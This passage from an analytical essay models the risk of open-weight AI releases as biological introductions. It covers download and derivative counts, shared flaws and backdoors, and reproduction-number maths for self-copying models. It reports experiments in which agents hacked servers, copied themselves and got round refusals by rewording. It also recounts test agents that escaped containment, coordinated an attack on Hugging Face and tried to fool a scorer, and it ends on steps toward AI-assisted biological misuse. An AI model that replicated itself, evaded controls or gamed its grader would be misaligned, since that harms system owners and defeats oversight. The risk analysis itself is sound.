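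N has to count the same thing that p describes. Multiplying a chance per attempted attack by a number of downloads would give a meaningless result. On Kaur's account, an expert who sends a hundred prompts and adjusts each one in light of the last answer has run one trial. p also depends on what counts as harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates failure rates under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful answers, a broader one adds any failure to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish.

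Whether one success is enough depends on the harm. One is enough if the harm is a single catastrophe. For a self-sustaining AI population, one surviving lineage would be enough, but only if its copies can replace their losses. For misuse that already happens, the chance of at least one case is 100%, so the expected number of cases, Np, is more informative. Calculating Np also does not require assuming independence.

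One developer's misjudgement can also be enough for a dangerous model to be published. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when any member of a group can act alone, and each follows their own judgement of the common good, someone acts more often than is best. If ten developers could each publish an equally dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 65%.

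## How many separate introductions a released model amounts to

Suppose each introduction of an open-weight model has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of leading to lasting harm. If the number of introductions, N, is the 817 models on one list of notable open releases, the chance of any such harm is about 0.08%. If N is the three billion downloads that one Chinese model family collected in six months, harm is practically certain. Neither answer means much, because p has to be the chance per model if N counts models, and the chance per download if N counts downloads.

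Nobody directly counts introductions, the occasions when people put copies to use outside the developer's control. There are good figures for models, downloads and derivatives, but only partial evidence about copies in use and very little about agents or attempts at harm, which matter most.

### Models and families

Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open models, hosts more than three million of them, according to 凤凰网科技's *中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news article on the company's autumn review of open AI. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a similar article on the summer review, reports that the number rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026. But Hugging Face gives each set of files its own page, called a repository, so five compressed versions of one model can count as five models.

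Curated lists are much shorter. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of notable open-weight models, listed 817 models from 270 organisations in September 2026. Many belong to families, groups of models that one developer trains in similar ways and often publishes in several sizes. With 270 organisations listed, there are probably hundreds of notable families. Such lists leave out obscure models, which can still do harm.

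The models in these counts also differ so much that a single p for all of them would be meaningless. *Beyond the Binary* found that some of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. Counting families is still useful in one way, because each new family is another chance that some developer has published a model with a serious flaw.

### Downloads

Alibaba's Qwen models had more than three billion downloads in the six months to August 2026, as Rai reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). Google's open models had 418 million in 2026 up to August, and Meta's had 227 million. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks about 1,500 mainline open models, put Qwen's all-time total at almost a billion in March. Downloads have grown fast, but the two Qwen figures were probably also counted differently.

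Three billion downloads in six months is about 16 million a day. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026), so people downloading models by hand probably don't account for most of that, even if many downloads came from other sites or from people without accounts. Much of the total probably comes from software that fetches the same files again whenever a server starts or a developer runs a test, so the download count overstates how many people have a model.

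Downloads also go mostly to small models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻. If Qwen's downloads followed the same split, about 30 million of its three billion would be of models with more than 100 billion parameters. For anyone worried about the most capable models, a figure like that is a better starting point than the total.

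Popularity is just as uneven between models. About 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Two large models came out on 4 September 2026. Soon after release, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had 410,000 downloads on Interconnects' index, while K2-Horizon-375B had 1,200.

Downloads can undercount use as well. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products. A cloud company that downloads a model once can also run it for millions of customers.

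### Derivative models

By the summer of 2026, developers had published 151,448 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, according to the passage of the summer review that Constellation Research quotes. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. Developers were publishing 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, which would add about 20,000 by the end of November. The autumn figure of more than 170,000 fits that rate.

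Alibaba gives a total of more than 300,000 derivatives. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, says the 151,448 figure covers only Hugging Face, so part of the difference probably comes from derivatives on other sites.

Many derivatives are close copies. The third-largest source, after Qwen and Google, is a community account called Unsloth, which compresses other developers' models and prepares them for fine-tuning. Compression lets people run a model on cheaper hardware, so it can increase the number of introductions, but the compressed model behaves much like the original. The count also excludes derivatives that companies keep private.

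For misuse, the most relevant derivatives are the ones without safeguards. Casper and colleagues roughly estimate that there are thousands of such text models, which would be less than 1% of the models on Hugging Face. That percentage isn't very reassuring because, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), one person's modification can put a model with weakened safeguards in the hands of many users. Ten thousand people who download one such model make more introductions than ten people who each make their own.

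### Copies in use

A running deployment comes closest to the definition of an introduction because somebody has put the copy to use. But it is hard to observe, since a model on a private server leaves no public trace.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from an investigation by the Republican chairmen of two US House committees. The House Select Committee on China announced it on 20 November in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The chairmen found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. They looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Low prices, easy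 customisation and good performance attracted businesses to the models.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives figures from the investigation. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, and one of them summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company had paid the developers anything, so none of this use would appear in sales figures.

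The chairmen want American companies to stop depending on Chinese AI, and they chose which companies to examine. Three large firms are enough to show that heavy use happens, but not how common it is. Data from online services suggest that it is common. Open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, in June 2026, as 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. On OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models, the six most popular models all came from Chinese developers. Both services count requests, so a few heavy users can dominate the totals.

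Airbnb's assistant could count as one deployment or as 80,000 introductions a day, which shows how awkward the unit is. Either way, a model that answers questions about check-in times has almost no chance of causing lasting harm. Counts of deployments therefore include a vast number that are nearly harmless, and the people who intend harm are probably the least likely to be counted.

### Agents and attempts at harm

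An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. For a self-sustaining AI population, the copies to count are agents with internet access, because a copy that can only answer questions has no way to obtain computers for more copies. There seems to be no good count of agents that run on open-weight models.

Activity on Hugging Face gives a rough idea of the trend. In September 2026, software that identifies itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories, according to 凤凰网科技. Such software also created about 6,500 Spaces (small hosted applications), up from about 3,000 in April. Between January and September, applications for agents and their tools made up about 20% of the new Spaces that Hugging Face could classify, up from 3% in 2024. But some of these agents may run on closed models, and agents that never upload anything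 to Hugging Face aren't counted.

For deliberate misuse, the best unit would be an attempt at harm. But the public mostly learns of successful attempts, and only when investigators can tell which model the attacker used. The House Homeland Security Committee describes a case in South Korea in which an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within a few days in late September and early October 2026. The attacker used an open-source AI tool for security testing that ran on a DeepSeek model. This could count as one attempt or several, and the outcomes were not independent because the attacker used the same tool against each institution.

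Nobody knows how many similar attacks failed, so we can't calculate a success rate, however many successful attacks we list. Biologists can calculate one for bird introductions because the records, despite their faults, include hundreds of failed releases.

There are probably far fewer serious attempts than downloads. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups. That reduces N for the most dangerous models, but p is presumably higher for these groups than for an ordinary user.

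### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand trials

Even a perfect count of deployments would not give the number of separate introductions, because copies of one model have identical weights and so are not independent. If one copy has a weakness that lets a hidden instruction take it over, or a tendency to deceive its user in certain situations, all the others have it too. A thousand copies of a model are more like a thousand clones than like Florida's brown anoles, which came from several different populations.

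Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a serious flaw. If it does, each deployment has a 10% chance of causing harm, and if it doesn't, no deployment can cause harm. The average p is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. If a thousand deployments were independent, that p would give a 63% chance of at least one harm. But either all the copies have the flaw or none do. If they have it, at least one of the thousand will almost certainly cause harm, so the chance of any harm is about 1%.

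The chance rises if the same thousand deployments come from several families, provided that each family has its own separate 1% chance of being flawed:

| How the 1,000 deployments are divided | Chance of at least one harm | Average number of harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 family with 1,000 deployments | 1.0% | 1 |
| 10 families with 100 deployments each | 9.6% | 1 |
| 100 families with 10 deployments each | 48% | 1 |
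| 1,000 families with 1 deployment each | 63% | 1 |

If each of a hundred model families had a thousand deployments of its own, a flaw in any family would almost certainly show up. The chance of seeing at least one flaw would then be about 63%, which is the chance that at least one family is flawed if each independently has a 1% chance of being flawed (1 − 0.99^100).

The average number of harms is the same in every row. With a single family, there are no harms 99% of the time and about a hundred the other 1%. If each harm would be a catastrophe, this concentration makes us safer, because a hundredth catastrophe adds little to the first. For smaller harms, it may make things worse, because a hundred simultaneous break-ins could overwhelm defenders who would have coped with one a month.

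In the example, a correlation of only about 0.1 between the outcomes of any two deployments of the same model is enough to produce this effect. Statisticians estimate that N correlated trials are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. For a thousand deployments, this gives about ten. Ten independent deployments with a p of 0.001 would have a 1% chance of causing any harm, which matches the answer above. This estimate works here because the flaw is either present or absent. It would be less accurate if the shared chance could take many values.

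### The general result

More generally, when many deployments share the same unknown chance of harm, the probability that at least one causes harm is lower than for independent deployments with the same average chance.

To prove this, let P be the shared chance that a deployment causes harm, and let p̄ be its average over the values we think it might take. For a given P, the N deployments are independent, so the chance that none causes harm is (1 − P)^N. The overall chance of no harm is the average of this over P, E[(1 − P)^N].

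Now consider the function f(x) = (1 − x)^N for x between 0 and 1. When N is at least 2, its second derivative, N(N − 1)(1 − x)^(N − 2), is never negative, so its graph bends upward. Mathematicians call such a function convex. Jensen's inequality states that for a convex function, the average of f(P) is at least as large as f applied to the average of P. This gives

E[(1 − P)^N] ≥ (1 − p̄)^N

Subtracting both sides from 1 reverses the inequality:

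1 − E[(1 − P)^N] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^N

The left side is the chance of at least one harm when the deployments share an uncertain P, and the right side is the chance when they are independent. The two are equal only if N is 1 or P is known exactly.

With two deployments, the gap between the two sides is exactly the variance of P, a standard measure of how uncertain P is. In the example, the chance is 0.19% instead of 0.1999%, a difference that hardly matters, but the gap becomes important as N grows.

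This is consistent with the earlier result, in which unequal users raised the chance of harm from 39% to 50%. The group in that case was certain to include one dangerous user, and only that person's identity was unknown, whereas here the group may pose no danger at all.

A shared flaw can also be easier to find before publication. If the flaw in the example existed, 50 test deployments would have only a 0.5% chance of passing without harm, so 50 clean tests would lower the probability that the model is flawed from 1% to about 0.005%. This works only if the tests recreate the conditions that bring out the flaw. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass between many people, which makes it easier for one of them to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. If no tester tries that input, clean tests provide no evidence against the backdoor, however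 many there are. If someone later sends the input to many copies, they may all misbehave together.

### What makes copies differ

Identical weights can lead to different outcomes because people give a model different prompts, tools and targets, and want different things from it. The example allows for some of this, since only a tenth of the deployments of a flawed model cause harm. But in the example, all the danger comes from the flaw. A criminal can also misuse a model that works as its developer intended, and one criminal's success may have little to do with another's.

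Suppose that the average p is still 0.001, but a tenth of it comes from local causes like these, which are independent between deployments, and the rest comes from a possible shared flaw, which now has a probability of 0.9%. The chance of at least one harm among a thousand deployments is then about 10%. If half of the risk comes from local causes, the chance is about 40%. The risk from the shared flaw can't exceed the probability that the flaw exists, but the risk from local causes keeps adding up as the number of deployments grows.

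So how many introductions a release should count as depends on the harm. If the harm comes from a hidden tendency in the weights, a thousand copies may be close to one trial. A thousand attempts by separate groups of criminals with separate plans may be closer to a thousand trials, although they will all fail if the model cannot do what they need.

Further training also makes copies differ. Someone who fine-tunes a model may unknowingly remove a flaw, but may also add one. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A fine-tuned derivative can therefore add a new chance of failure to those it inherits. A compressed copy adds much less that is new, which is another reason 170,000 Qwen derivatives don't amount to 170,000 separate trials.

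### How separate the families are

The table above is based on the assumption that families are independent, which isn't true of real ones. Tse and colleagues warn that when a large share of applications is built on a few base models, an unresolved flaw in one of those models can cause failures in many places at once. A fix works only where users choose to install it.

Models with different names may share a base. 华尔街见闻 reports that in the first seven months of 2026, most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters from American organisations were Chinese models that those organisations had fine-tuned, compressed, converted to another format or adapted to particular chips. AMD, an American chipmaker, uploaded many converted versions of very large models in that period but no original base model of that size. A list sorted by country or company would therefore exaggerate the variety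 among the largest models.

Distillation also links model families, though less visibly. A developer distils a model by training a new one on the old one's outputs, so the new model may pick up some of the old one's mistakes and habits along with its skills. According to Smalley, the House investigation cites findings by federal investigators that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from leading American models. If those findings are right, some habits may have passed from closed American models to open Chinese ones, and from those to American derivatives. Developers also train on much of the same public text, which can give their models the same errors even when neither developer has copied the other.

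How much shared lineage matters depends on how reliably flaws pass from one model family to another. Suppose a hundred families belong to ten lineages, and each family has a 1% chance of being flawed. The chance that at least one family is flawed is 9.6% if all flaws come from the lineage, about 42% if half of the risk comes from the lineage and half from each family's own training, and 63% if the families are fully independent. A count of model names is not enough to tell which figure is closest to the truth.

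A new model from an unrelated developer can raise the chance of at least one failure caused by flawed weights more than another million copies of an existing model would. The extra copies mostly increase the damage if the existing model is flawed.

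## Whether released AI could copy and sustain itself

The counts so far cover copies that people start. The starlings released in Central Park multiplied to about 200 million by breeding, so nobody had to release more. If a running copy of a model could start further copies on other computers, a few introductions might be enough to found a large and lasting population. This depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new working copies that each copy produces.

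### The threshold at R = 1

Suppose a copy tries to copy itself 20 times before defenders remove it, and each attempt has a 6% chance of success. On average it makes 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 new copies, so R is 1.2. The 6% comes from an experiment described below, but the 20 is only for illustration.

An average above one doesn't guarantee survival. There is a 29% chance that all 20 attempts fail (0.94^20), and the copy's descendants may die out later even if some succeed. Let q be the chance that a copy's whole line eventually dies out. For that to happen, each of the 20 attempts must either fail, with probability 0.94, or produce a copy whose own line dies out, with probability 0.06q. This gives

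q = (0.94 + 0.06q)^20

The smallest solution is about 0.67, so one founder has a 33% chance of starting a line that lasts. With three founders, the chance that at least one line lasts is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%.

If each copy makes only ten attempts, R is 0.6. The equation then has no solution below q = 1, so the population is certain to die out, as it is whenever R is one or less. The right-hand side of the equation, plotted against q, is a curve that bends upward and reaches 1 at q = 1, where its slope is R. If R is at most one, the curve stays above the diagonal line until that point, so the two sides are equal only there. If R is above one, the curve also crosses the diagonal at a lower value of q, which is the chance of extinction.

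| Attempts per copy, at 6% each | R | Chance of lasting with 1 founder | With 3 founders | With 100 founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 17 | 1.02 | 4% | 12% | over 98% |
| 20 | 1.2 | 33% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 2.4 | 89% | over 99% | over 99.9% |

This is the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, with p as the chance that one founder's line lasts. When R is below one, p is zero, so adding founders can't make the population last. When R is well above one, one or two founders are usually enough. The number of founders matters most when R is only slightly above one. If p is 4%, for example, a hundred founders raise the chance that the population lasts to about 98%.

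A population below the threshold can still do damage before it disappears. When R is 0.6, each founder leads to an average of 2.5 copies, including itself (1/(1 − 0.6)). A thousand founders would lead to about 2,500 copies in total, although the chance that any were left after 20 rounds of copying would be under 4%.

If people keep starting new founder copies, the population may not die out. With R at 0.6 and ten new founders in each round, about 25 copies would be running at any time for as long as the supply continued. Biologists call this a sink population, one that persists only because individuals keep arriving from elsewhere. They usually tell a sink from an established population by stopping the arrivals and seeing whether the population persists, but nobody can stop people from running weights that are already public.

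The calculation also assumes that copies succeed or fail independently and that there are always more computers to take over. In reality, R would fall as copies used up the most vulnerable machines, and one security fix could lower it for every copy at once. So a population that starts with R above one can still die out.

### Experiments with open-weight models

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests of whether models can copy themselves to other machines. The team works at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI. They told an agent to break into a server they had deliberately made vulnerable, copy its own weights and supporting software there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

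The team tested several of Alibaba's Qwen models. They then used successful copies of the larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, as the starting point for a second and third round of copying. Sometimes the model refused to take part, and the rates that Air and colleagues highlight leave those runs out. Their counts also allow a rate over all runs:

| Model and round | Successful runs | Rate without refusals | Rate over all runs |
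|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, first round | 16 | 33% of 48 | 27% of 59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first round | 9 | 19% of 47 | 7% of 124 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, second round | 10 | 9% of 114 | 9% of 114 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third round | 6 | 6% of 94 | 1.4% of 421 |

R depends heavily on which rate is used. Twenty attempts give an R of 1.2 at a rate of 6%, but only about 0.3 at 1.4%. Refusals would probably not stop someone who wanted the copies to spread. Air and colleagues found that the refusals were inconsistent and that rewording the task could get around them. Someone could also choose a derivative model without safeguards.

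Even without refusals, the 6% is a rough figure because it comes from six successes in 94 runs. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 13%, so with 20 attempts per copy, R could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.6. The experiment is too small to show which side of the threshold the model would be on, even if every other number in the example were right.

Digital weights don't degrade when copied, and each round used a server with a different weakness, so the falling rates don't necessarily mean that copies get worse at copying. Air and colleagues report that copies mostly kept their abilities, with some variation between targets. Much of the loss came at the stage of moving and starting the model. In the third round, the agent gained full control of the server in 96% of runs without refusals but produced a working copy in only 6%.

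Between rounds, the researchers usually saved a copy and restarted it themselves. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada and didn't intervene as it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn. Each new copy received the original instruction from the copy before it. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. This shows that repeated copying is possible, but one chain isn't enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

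Closed models improved quickly at the same task, though only one tested, Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Qwen3.6-27B. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs without refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4, released seven months later, succeeded in 33% of runs. These models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. A closed model could therefore start a population of open-weight models. Some agents downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, without anyone suggesting it. Public weights can thus work like a plant's seed bank, the dormant seeds from which a population can regrow after every living plant has died.

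In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how far copies could spread through a network. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by patching the flaws those attacks rely on. Guan and colleagues built a worm that used an open-weight model to work out a separate approach for each machine. They ran it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, to which they had added common real-world weaknesses.

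After seven days without human help, the worm had gained high-level control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies in a run averaged about five generations and reached seven at most. The worm also exploited three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended, because it could read the public warnings about them. Slow fixes for known flaws therefore give less protection against such a worm.

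Some of those 20.4 copies depended on others. The network included small devices that can't run a large model, so infected machines with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs AI models, ran the model for the copies on those devices. If defenders removed every infected GPU machine, the copies on small devices would have no model to direct them. The number of copies that could found a new population alone was therefore smaller than 20.4. But removing one GPU machine would not have stopped the worm, because the small devices that relied on it could have used another.

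Guan and colleagues also argue that earlier tests underrated small open-weight models. Such models lose track of long tasks and lack specialised knowledge, but the team's supporting software made up for much of this by giving the model the right information at the right time. R therefore depends on the surrounding software as well as the weights, so a model that can't sustain itself when its developer publishes it may be able to after someone writes better software for it.

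### From a test network to the internet

Neither experiment measured R outside a laboratory, and copying is harder in the real world. In the Palisade tests, each server had one simple weakness and no defensive layers, such as software that detects intruders. The servers also stored login details in places where real servers rarely keep them. The agent knew the name of its target, but an agent on the open internet would have to find targets itself.

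The need for a GPU restricts the habitat further. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two expensive data-centre GPUs, though Qwen3.6-27B needed only one. Air and colleagues say that few servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs, and they think that finding servers that are suitable, reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to copying in the wild. As with the chukar partridges in Minnesota, releasing more founders would not help much if they had almost nowhere to live. But this habitat is growing, because companies are installing more GPUs and developers are making smaller models more capable.

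An agent could also rent a computer instead of breaking into one. Air and colleagues put the price of one suitable GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy running all year would have to earn or steal roughly $9,000 to $18,000. To keep R above one, it would also need enough money to start at least one successor. Renting avoids the search for vulnerable GPU servers, but it leaves payment records and requires accounts that a provider can close.

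The speed of removal matters as much as the success rate. In the Palisade tests, each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If an agent made one attempt an hour and 6% succeeded, R (the average number of new copies each copy makes) would pass one when copies survived for about 17 hours on average. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that lasted that long could make 240 attempts, so R would reach one if one attempt in 240 succeeded.

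That calculation is probably too pessimistic about detection. A hidden copy of a large model moves a lot of data and keeps a GPU busy, which an ordinary intruder doesn't have to do, and defenders who use AI may find it faster. The calculation also assumes that each copy can find 240 suitable machines that other copies haven't already taken. Still, it shows that a low success rate per attempt doesn't by itself put a model below the threshold. The same model could have an R well below one on a carefully watched network and above one among neglected servers, and a population can survive if R is above one in just one place.

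In both experiments, people also told the agents to spread, so the results show that the agents could spread, not that they tend to do so on their own. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as models' measured ability to do it rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite tests in which models tried to copy themselves, usually after researchers gave them a specific reason, such as telling a model that its developer would replace it.

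If anyone can download a model's weights, the model's lack of a tendency to copy itself is weak protection, because one person could instruct it to do so and each copy could pass the instruction on, as happened in the chain from Canada to India. A criminal who launched such a worm would presumably consent to its spread at first. The worm would become a self-sustaining AI population if it could carry on after the criminal lost interest or tried to stop it.

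### Rogue replication and the Hugging Face incident

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out a "rogue replication" threat model in 2024, before these experiments. According to Air and colleagues, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. A closed model would first have to get its weights out of the company that holds them. An open-weight model's weights are already public, but it would still have to obtain computers and avoid removal.

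No one had demonstrated the whole process at the time, but researchers tested parts of it in 2025. On RepliBench, which tests the separate skills that self-replication requires, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when given ten tries. Another team got an open-weight Qwen model to copy itself in 70% of runs, but had given it access to the machine it copied itself to.

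Leading companies meanwhile gave autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't affect whether the company releases a model.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, but it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, set up a message board on a shared internal service, and used it to coordinate an attack on outside systems.

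*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines between 11 and 13 July and obtained credentials and some private data.

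The agents were trying to pass the test, not to survive. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Many agents were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer and hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how it worked. METR found that some agents took risks to gather information for the others, and that these risks crashed or ended their own runs. Natural selection usually favours such behaviour in an organism only if it helps close relatives, though many of these agents were copies of the same model.

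Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers but ran here with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had not published the weights of either model, so the incident was not an introduction of an open-weight model.

It was not establishment either, because the growth came from new introductions rather than reproduction. More agents joined the board as OpenAI launched further batches for its tests. The attack on Hugging Face declined sharply when a large share of the runs ended early on 12 July, including the runs of all the main coordinators that METR identified. OpenAI began stopping the remaining tests soon after an alert on 19 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family and had locked away the weights, but it found and stopped one more version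 on 29 July.

Some of what the agents built outlasted individual runs. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July, which incidentally erased an earlier message board, but agents set up a new one within days. On 19 July, agents using another internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the service. Counting only running copies would therefore miss information that persists after the agents that produced it have stopped, and that later agents can use without being descendants of the earlier ones.

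The delay in stopping the attack is also worrying, because OpenAI had more control than defenders would normally have. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to the tests but decided they didn't need to stop them. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. If somebody had run an equally capable open-weight model on private computers, Hugging Face could still have blocked the attack, but no company could have withdrawn the weights. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

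Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, uses the incident to distinguish events that news reports often conflate. Agents had broken out of the environment meant to contain them and had broken into other people's systems. Sourbut classes full escape as a different kind of event, which was still hypothetical in October 2026 but perhaps near. Similarly, an animal that gets out of its cage and into a neighbour's house has not founded a wild population, especially if its owner can still catch it.

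The incident intensified a public disagreement about how close full escape might be. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Vishal Misra, a computing professor, replied that the agents had done what their training prepared them to do and that the security around them was very lax.

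Misra's objection is about why the agents attacked, and it doesn't settle whether a population of agents could last. Muskrats colonised Europe without intending to, after escaping from farms and finding somewhere to breed. An agent that copies itself because this helps with an assigned task adds to R just as much as one that values its own survival. The weak security around the tests is only slightly reassuring, since many computers on the internet are poorly protected too. But R can't be estimated from the incident, because the agents depended on OpenAI to run them throughout. The incident is stronger evidence that agents can find and use other people's machines than that they can keep themselves running there.

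### Domesticated or feral

A population that lasted might also change. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *PNAS* in 2026 that AI systems could become evolvable, meaning that natural selection could act on them. Selection requires copies that vary, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer successors because of those differences. If copies of a model ever met these conditions outside human control, those best at spreading and avoiding removal would become more common, whatever their developers intended.

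The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that AI is domesticated rather than feral. On this view, people decide which models to train further, copy or abandon, and they tend to keep the useful and obedient ones, which should make AI more docile over time.

This describes most AI today well. The 170,000 derivatives of Qwen exist because people made them, and a model that nobody wants gets few downloads. But the argument depends on people keeping control of reproduction. Domestic pigs have founded feral populations in many countries despite generations of breeding by farmers. Once the pigs were breeding outside the farm, which ones reproduced depended more on survival in the wild than on what farmers wanted.

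Human selection can also favour traits that nobody wanted. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may be one reason the model used similar methods in the July tests. OpenAI chose what to reward, but its measure of success also rewarded some cheating. Breeders make a similar mistake when they select for one visible trait and get a harmful one with it.

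The experiments show little sign of evolution so far. The Palisade copies carried the same weights and the same instruction from one machine to the next. They differed in small ways, for example in how the agent had set up its software, but there is no evidence that these differences made later copies spread better. Without useful differences that pass from copy to copy, a population might grow, but it would not evolve by natural selection. That could change if agents began to fine-tune their successors or rewrite the instructions they passed on.

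If copies do vary, the number of founders matters even when R is below one. In the earlier case, a thousand founders with an R of 0.6 produce about 1,500 new copies before the population dies out. If one new copy in 10,000 is a variant with an R of 1.2, the chance that such a variant appears and founds a lasting line is about 5%. With ten thousand founders, the chance is about 39%. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented and might be far too high. But the calculation weakens the rule that releases are harmless as long as R is below one, because each failed line is another chance for a self-sustaining variant to appear. People can also supply the variant themselves by publishing a more capable derivative or better supporting software.

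A model can persist through domestication. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that people may keep a model running because it is useful. Such a model doesn't need to break into computers, because its users pay for them, repair the model when it fails and start new copies when demand grows, as Airbnb and DoorDash do with Chinese models. It could remain in use for many years even if its R without human help were zero.

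Unlike a self-sustaining AI population, these copies run with people's consent. If the model turns out to be dangerous, ordinary users can therefore switch it off and have no reason to hide it from defenders. But each user has to find out about the problem and decide that fixing it is worth the trouble. A company that has built its customer service around a model may be slow to replace it, particularly if the danger falls mainly on other people.

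The distinction between the two kinds of persistence could also become unclear. Suppose an agent does paid work and shares the income with whoever owns the computer it runs on. The owner might not know exactly what the agent does and would have little reason to ask. If this allowed a copy to try to copy itself 20 times instead of ten before somebody removed it, R in the earlier example would rise from 0.6 to 1.2 without any improvement in the model.

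## Lasting harm through deliberate misuse

A model that cannot copy itself can still do lasting harm if someone deliberately misuses it. That person only has to run the model long enough to get the help they want, and can then delete it. The model doesn't need to spread, earn money or hide from defenders.

Each attempt needs someone willing to cause serious harm and able to try, so the number of such people limits N. But unlike released starlings, attackers can learn from a failure, pick an easier target or recruit someone with the skill they lack. A determined person's tenth attempt may therefore be more likely to succeed than the first.

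### From a download to an attack

To attack with a biological weapon and an AI model's help, a person has to get through several steps. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, where each chance assumes that the person got through the steps before it. Publishing the weights affects some steps much more than others:

| Step | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Intending mass harm | Probably small, though a well-known attack might inspire others |
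| Obtaining a capable model | Large: no company can refuse a customer or close an account, but the biggest models still need costly hardware |
| Removing or avoiding safeguards | Large: people can alter the model and make any number of attempts in private |
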